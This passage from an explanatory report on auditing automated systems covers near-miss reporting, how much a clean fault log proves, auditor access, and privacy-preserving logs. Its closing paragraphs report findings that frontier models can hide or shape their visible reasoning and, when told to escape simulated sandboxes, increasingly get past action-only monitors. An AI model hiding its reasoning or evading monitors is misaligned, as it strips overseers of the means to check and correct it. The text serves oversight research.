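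Regulators could reasonably leave masked faults out of mandatory reports. A large service may retry thousands of requests an hour, and a regulator would learn little from receiving a report of each one. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations collect near misses internally, protect the people who report them, and use the reports to update tests and guidance. A regulator could still require a report when a critical system loses its last backup, since that happens rarely and the next fault will cause an outage.

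### What a clean log proves

Suppose an auditor examines the insurer's log for June and finds no faults. What follows depends on how likely the system was to record one. Let π be the probability, before anyone looks at the log, that a fault occurred in June, and let d be the probability that the system would have detected and logged it. If the log never contains false entries, the probability that a fault occurred despite the clean log is

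π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

If π is 20%, the probability falls to 2.4% when d is 90%, but only to 11% when d is 50%. If the monitor was broken, d is zero and the probability stays at 20%, so the auditor learns nothing from the log.

The auditor can't calculate d from the log, so the auditor's file should include the results of drills, which provide the best estimate. The insurer could also plant a harmless test fault every day and log its detection. A June log with 30 detected test faults and no real ones is much better evidence than an empty log, because it shows that the monitor was running. If Xerox's engineers had tested every part of the Alto 2 memory card this way, they would have noticed much sooner that a quarter of each card had no working error detection.

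Even then, the auditor can conclude only that the system probably had no faults of the kinds the monitor can detect. Wrong outputs that nobody checked and faults at a supplier leave no entry. The conclusion also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in the data, the model and its surroundings among the reasons to repeat an assessment.

The auditor's access matters as much as the log. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets the auditor query the system and see its outputs, from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and internal test results. The earlier proof about outputs shows that a black-box auditor can't detect a perfectly masked fault. White-box access wouldn't reveal that the keyword rules had replaced the model for ten days. For most masked faults, the auditor needs the operational records.

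Those records may contain private information. A log of the insurer's letters could reveal who is having which operation. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered logs that show each reader only the parts they need. The auditor might first see times, versions and error counts, then request particular letters if something looks wrong. They also suggest cryptographic checks, which can show that nobody altered an entry afterwards, but not that the system logged everything.

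A lack of recorded harm is even weaker evidence. According to the robot survey, it may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck.

Auditors of systems built on language models may also have a record of the model's written reasoning, but this record is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model could therefore detect a bad tool result and work around it without either step appearing in the transcript.

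An auditor can rely more on the harness's record of tool calls and results, which the model doesn't write. But actions alone may not reveal enough. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.
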